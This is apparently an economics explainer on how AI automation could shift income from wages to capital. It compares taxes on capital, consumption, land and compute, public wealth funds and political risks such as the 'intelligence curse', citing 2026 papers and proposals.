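The top fifth holds 87% of the total. The bank estimates that a household in this group needs its portfolio to rise by only 4% to make up for a 1% loss of pay. That makes sense if the loss is permanent, because a 4% gain on shares worth six years' pay equals about a quarter of a year's pay, which yields roughly 1% of pay every year at a 4% annual return. On the same assumptions, a household in the bottom 40% would need its shares to rise by more than 25%.

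Owning shares gives less protection against lost wages to the people who seem to need it most. Households over 55 hold 79% of the shares, while the signs of lost work are strongest among people in their early twenties. Someone who never gets a first job as a programmer won't have that salary to invest in shares.

AI has already made shareholders wealthier. American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion in the two years to early 2026, and directly held shares accounted for half of that. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to produce nearly 40% of the S&P 500's earnings growth this year and next. These figures show how unequal ownership is, but not whether it is becoming more unequal. They also leave out stakes in private AI companies. *Capital in the 22nd Century* pointed out that ordinary savers can't buy these stakes directly.

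### What to watch

The models differ most on whether machines can eventually work without people, and a few statistics are directly relevant to that question. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 American indicators that should change if AI starts to transform growth. On 1 July 2026 its team, which includes Brynjolfsson and Trammell, saw no decisive evidence of this. They rated two indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral.

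Capital's share of income is one of the two strong indicators, but the rating doesn't mean AI caused the rise. The team fits a trend to data up to 2019 and asks how unusual recent values would be if the series had stayed near its 2010 level. A rise that began long before modern AI can therefore count as strong evidence simply by continuing. The other strong indicator, the share of software and research in business assets, also continues an old trend.

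A better test of Restrepo's and Trammell's expectations is how much of the money spent on a product goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a robot costs $100. The company that assembles it pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 and spends $50 on parts, and the makers of the parts pay $20 in wages and keep $30. Capital receives $50 in total, so its share is 50%. If that share reached 100% for robots, chips and the power they use, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labour.

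| Observation | What it would support | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the whole supply chain | Near 100%, growth without human labour | Flat or slightly falling |
| Growth in output per hour | A lasting jump, transformative AI | No break from recent levels |
| Real interest rates | A large rise, expectations of very fast growth | Elevated, but not decisively outside the historical range |
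| Pay in work that AI can't do | Rising with output, human bottlenecks | High premiums at data centre sites, no slowdown in blue-collar pay |
| Spending by AI companies as a share of output | Most of output, an economy that mainly serves machines | About 2% of American GDP |

Rising pay in jobs that AI can't do would be hard to interpret. Jones expects it because such work is the bottleneck, but wages also rise in Korinek and Suh's model until most tasks are automated. Pay in a job that a machine can do is more informative. Imas is right about that job if customers keep paying a person well when a cheap and capable machine is available, and Restrepo is right if pay drops to the cost of the machine. Customer service and routine programming may provide this test much sooner than blue-collar work, which can't provide it until robots improve.

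Goldman Sachs economists expect AI investment of about $600 billion in the United States this year, a tenth of all business fixed investment, and put the worldwide total at around $1 trillion. People own the companies doing this spending, and it would support the idea of an economy run for machines only if it kept growing without any prospect of human customers. AI agents that hire people directly are still too few to show up in any national statistic.

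## Can ownership and taxes spread the income?

A collapse in wages would not make people poor if they had enough income from other sources. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict in *Life after work* that full automation will push wages down, possibly below subsistence, while investments, rent and government transfers make most people far richer than they are now. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, and they write that they want to bring this future about as soon as possible.

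They compare it with the end of child labour. Farm families needed their children's work until machines made them rich enough to do without it. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now, and they expect it to keep rising as countries grow richer. Their closest comparison is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens get pensions of at least $5,700 a month. In this comparison, AI systems would do the work that migrants do in Qatar, and all people would live as Qatari citizens do.

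They also calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost some $40 trillion a year, which is affordable at 13 or 14% of a GDP of roughly $300 trillion. But the calculation assumes that income from machines would yield as much tax as wages do today.

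Present tax systems would not achieve that, because they rely mainly on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on wages can raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

where e measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If e is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output at a labour share of 60%, 26% at a labour share of 30%, and 5% at a labour share of 5%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. With a labour share of 30%, the government could raise that much from wages only by taxing them at more than 80%.

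### People who own little

Barnett and colleagues think even small holdings of capital will probably pay for a comfortable retirement. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

Suppose capital earned all income and people owned it in those proportions. If output rose tenfold, the poorer half would receive 1% of the new total, which equals 10% of today's total. Their average income would be a fifth of today's overall average. Output would have to rise fiftyfold for them to reach that average, and people with no capital would get nothing however much output rose.

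Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing might live dreary lives or even starve, though they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies. Their optimism therefore depends much more on transfers than on what people already own.

To see how heavy the necessary tax would be, take an economy that produces 100, of which workers earn 60. Over 20 years wages fall to zero, and all output becomes income from capital. A flat tax on that income then pays for transfers:

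| Growth per year | Output after 20 years | Tax to replace half the old wages | Tax to replace all the old wages | Tax to give people 60% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2% | 149 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 265 | 11% | 23% | 60% |
| 10% | 673 | 4% | 9% | 60% |

Fast growth makes it cheap to protect people's standard of living, but it doesn't reduce the cost of protecting their share of income. If other public spending stayed at a quarter of output, replacing only the old wages would bring the total tax in the 5% row to about 48%. If wages disappeared faster, within five years, while output grew by 5% a year, replacing them would by itself take a tax of 47% instead of 23%.

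### Taxing capital or consumption

The growth rate in the table is fixed, but a tax on capital can slow growth by reducing saving. When better technology drives growth, a lower saving rate mostly makes an economy poorer without permanently changing its growth rate. If machines can build more machines without people, saving less also lowers the growth rate. Trammell and Patel accept slower growth and still favour a high, progressive tax on capital, because they see no other way to keep ownership from concentrating.

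Suppose an economy has machines worth 100 that return 20% a year. Their owners save three quarters of their after-tax income, and the government pays out all the revenue to people who spend it. The last row replaces the tax on capital income with one that doubles the price of everything the owners buy.

| Tax | Growth of capital | Paid out in the first year | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
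| 20% of capital income | 12% | 4 | 39 | 372 |
| 40% of capital income | 9% | 8 | 45 | 251 |
| 60% of capital income | 6% | 12 | 38 | 123 |
| 100% on owners' consumption | 15% | 2.5 | 41 | 670 |

The 60% tax raises three times as much as the 20% tax at first, about the same after 20 years, and a third as much after 40. The consumption tax raises the least in the first year, when people who have just lost their wages may need the money most, but eventually raises by far the most.

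Korinek and Lockwood attribute the difference to how each tax treats people who delay spending. At a return of 8%, a 50% tax on capital income reduces what $100 of savings can buy next year by less than 4%, but what it can buy in 30 years by 68%. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whenever people spend, so it gives them no reason to spend sooner. They prove that it is equivalent to taxing wages and taxing existing wealth once, while leaving later returns untaxed. They therefore want consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as labour's share of income falls. Replacing all current US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

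Very high rates would encourage evasion and push people to do more things themselves instead of paying for them. A government could also struggle to convince people that the rate would stay constant, and owners who expected a cut would postpone their spending. Trammell and Patel's main concern is that a flat consumption tax makes spending more equal but leaves the families who save most free to buy up everything else.

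A consumption tax would also raise little if owners had all they wanted and reinvested nearly everything, or if AI systems controlled the capital and spent it on their own projects. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government in such an economy to someone harvesting from a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best policy is to take about 4% of the AI systems' capital each year, which equals the rate at which people discount the future. The figure rises to 11% with capital that returns 20% and different assumptions about how people value future consumption. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, discloses that Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that the company had no input into the paper.

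### Albrecht's objection

Albrecht argues that as long as labour still matters, workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. Savers need a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less until machines become scarce enough to earn it again. With fewer machines, workers produce and earn less.

The production function used earlier, with an elasticity of 2, shows the size of the effect. Suppose savers need a 4% annual return and machines lose 8% of their value each year, so machines must earn 12%. A tax of one third on the return after depreciation raises the required 12% to 14%, because savers then need 6% before tax to keep 4%. The table compares pay with its level before capital began to accumulate.

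| | Capital per worker | Average wage | Wage plus all the tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | × 9 | × 1.8 | × 1.8 |
| Tax of a third, savers insist on 4% | × 4 | × 1.4 | × 1.7 |
| Tax of a third, savers accept a lower return | × 9 | × 1.8 | × 2.2 |

In the second row, workers lose even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that a worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad but not from saving less. In his view, Trammell and Patel have to assume that savers respond strongly to returns when they argue that capital will accumulate explosively, but that savers respond weakly when they argue that a capital tax will help workers.

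The two requirements conflict less than Albrecht suggests. The spiral of ownership depends on people who keep saving whatever happens, and such people bear the taxes levied on them, as in the last row. His objection also weakens as automation advances. Once machines can replace workers one for one, as in Restrepo's model, having fewer machines no longer lowers the wage, though people who live on transfers would still lose from slower growth. Albrecht's argument is strongest for the decades before machines reach that point, but he notes that governments could still tax consumption or land instead.

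### What the other instruments would do

The instruments differ in their effects on saving, on the location of capital and on who owns it:

| Instrument | Saving | Capital flight | Concentration of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Falls | Severe unless countries cooperate | Falls directly |
| Flat consumption tax, paid back equally | Little change | Little, though rich people may emigrate | Can keep rising while spending becomes more equal |
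| Inheritance tax | Falls less than under a capital tax | Some, through trusts and emigration | Falls once a generation |
| Land and resource taxes | Little change | None for the land itself | Small effect while resources earn little |
| Publicly owned compute | Depends on how the state pays for it | Little if the state builds it, more if it seizes it | Private concentration falls, and state control rises |
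| Wider share ownership | Depends on who pays for the shares | Some if companies must hand over shares | Falls as long as people keep their shares |

Capital flight could become much faster if returns rise. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere because they need no local workers.

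Countries can pressure tax havens. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax and got Switzerland to give up bank secrecy. But a haven full of robot factories might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor, though they call this hope tenuous.

Inheritance taxes are less of a deterrent to saving, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer. But the rates would still have to be high. In the earlier example of two families, the ratio between their fortunes could rise from 10 to 27 in 30 years, and an inheritance tax would have to take 63% of the richer fortune every 30 years to keep it at 10. If both families' returns doubled, the tax would have to take 85%. Longer lives would also make inheritances less frequent.

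Owners cannot move land abroad, and taxing land does not reduce its supply. But natural resources earn so little that taxing away all their income would replace only a twelfth of a 60% labour share. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits, all of which pay owners more than it would take to maintain the supply. Land taxes could raise far more if land became as scarce as Barnett expects in the long run.

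Restrepo suggests public ownership of compute, which would send the main source of income in his model directly to the public. The state would not have to plan production itself. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all capital while AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. This arrangement would avoid the waste of breaking up large pools of capital, but whoever controlled the state would control almost everything.

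*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a milder version from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about AI. Countries would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper treats this as equivalent to a capital tax, except that companies would find it harder to evade because they would pay before building anything.

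Growiec and colleagues favour "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake that pays a share of capital income. Unlike a fixed cash payment, this payout grows automatically with the economy. They stress that people must not be able to sell these stakes, or ownership would soon concentrate again. One proposal would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not reduce what it owed.

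Economists disagree about taxes on AI software. Korinek and Lockwood support taxing the tokens that consumers use, but not those that businesses use, because taxing a step in production makes the economy less efficient. Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to become nearly useless in the long run. They argue that once software is plentiful, the income goes to the owners of the scarce hardware that runs it. The same three economists find a temporary reason to tax AI in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026). In their model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once it has made office work so unrewarding that office workers consider switching to manual jobs.

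### Would rulers still want to share?

All these instruments depend on governments wanting to use them, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that governments will. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, they argue that states and companies invest in people partly because they need workers and taxpayers. Once AI produces the revenue, that incentive disappears, as it has in some oil states. They call this "the intelligence curse".

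Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent revolution, and that elites with capable AI and robots would have no reason to support a basic income. This casts doubt on Barnett and colleagues' forecast, because social spending may have risen with GDP as a result of workers becoming more useful and better organised. If so, the trend would not continue once machines replaced workers.

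Outcomes can vary widely among countries with similar income from natural resources. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers spend money on the population when they fear for their position.

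Democracies have done better at sharing oil income. Norway saves its oil income in a public fund, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a similar fund. In both places, voters could already remove the government when the oil money began to arrive. Qatar, the example Barnett and colleagues chose, shares generously with its citizens but not with the migrants who do most of the work. People in countries without AI companies could be excluded in the same way.

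Several of these states shared their oil income even though none needed most of its people to produce the oil, which counts against the strictest form of the intelligence curse. But they all needed human soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders. A government with machines in those roles would have much less to fear from such refusals.

Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to do damage as well as from being needed for production. AI may give many more people that ability, and Trammell and Patel think societies could find a safe way to turn it into a say over laws and resources. They compare this to people going to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit. They add that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

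A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in the comments on their essay that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. If people did have leverage from such weapons, rulers would treat a large, free population as a danger and try to control it. The objection is strong because the ability to cause destruction is a poor foundation for a stable democracy. Elections are a better foundation, provided voters secure their claims while the state still depends on people to carry out its orders.

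Barnett and colleagues are less worried about politics. They point out that governments already redistribute a great deal although the rich would prefer less, and that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. This is good evidence about democracies in which most voters work, but full automation would change those conditions.

Drago and Laine want ordinary people to own AI systems trained on their own data and running on affordable hardware, instead of hoping for a basic income. That would give people more independence, but it would bring in little money if Growiec and colleagues are right that income will go to those who own large amounts of compute and robots.

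### Proposals in 2026

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public half of the largest American AI companies, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). The shares would be worth about $7 trillion. An independent commission would manage them and could block company decisions that harmed the public. An initial dividend of 5% would pay everyone about $1,000 a year. That is about 2% of what Americans now earn from work per person, so the fund would have to grow many times over before it could replace wages.

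The idea is popular. Nearly seven in ten Americans supported a compulsory transfer from AI companies, Diamant reported in July (*Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026). Most wanted the companies to hand over half their stock, according to Tilo (*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, 2026). President Trump has also said he wants the public to get a share of the AI boom, according to Hembree (*Who Gets the AI Money?*, 2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

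Sanders cites the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from the industries behind such funds. An oil field keeps its value and can't move, whereas an AI company can lose its lead within a year, and its staff can leave to start another. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

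A government that owned half the industry would also lose money whenever it restricted the industry. If the dividends went into the general budget, they could bring on the intelligence curse, because the state would depend less on its taxpayers. Paying the dividends directly to citizens, as Alaska does, gives voters a reason to defend the arrangement. Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings mainly as insurance. The public gains a lot if AI companies become enormously profitable, and the government does not need to predict whether they will.

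In June Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States that ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At around 5% unemployment, it would extend the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns to all working-age adults, and would let companies fund them partly with AI shares. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm. For unemployment above historical peaks, it lists options such as higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, levies on AI use, a basic income and public wealth funds, but does not yet endorse any of them. The company writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but does not name an amount.

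Anthropic wants the accounts to start early because they take time to grow. An account that began with $1,000 and earned 8% a year would hold about $4,000 after 18 years. At 20% a year, it would hold about $27,000, still less than many people now earn in a year.
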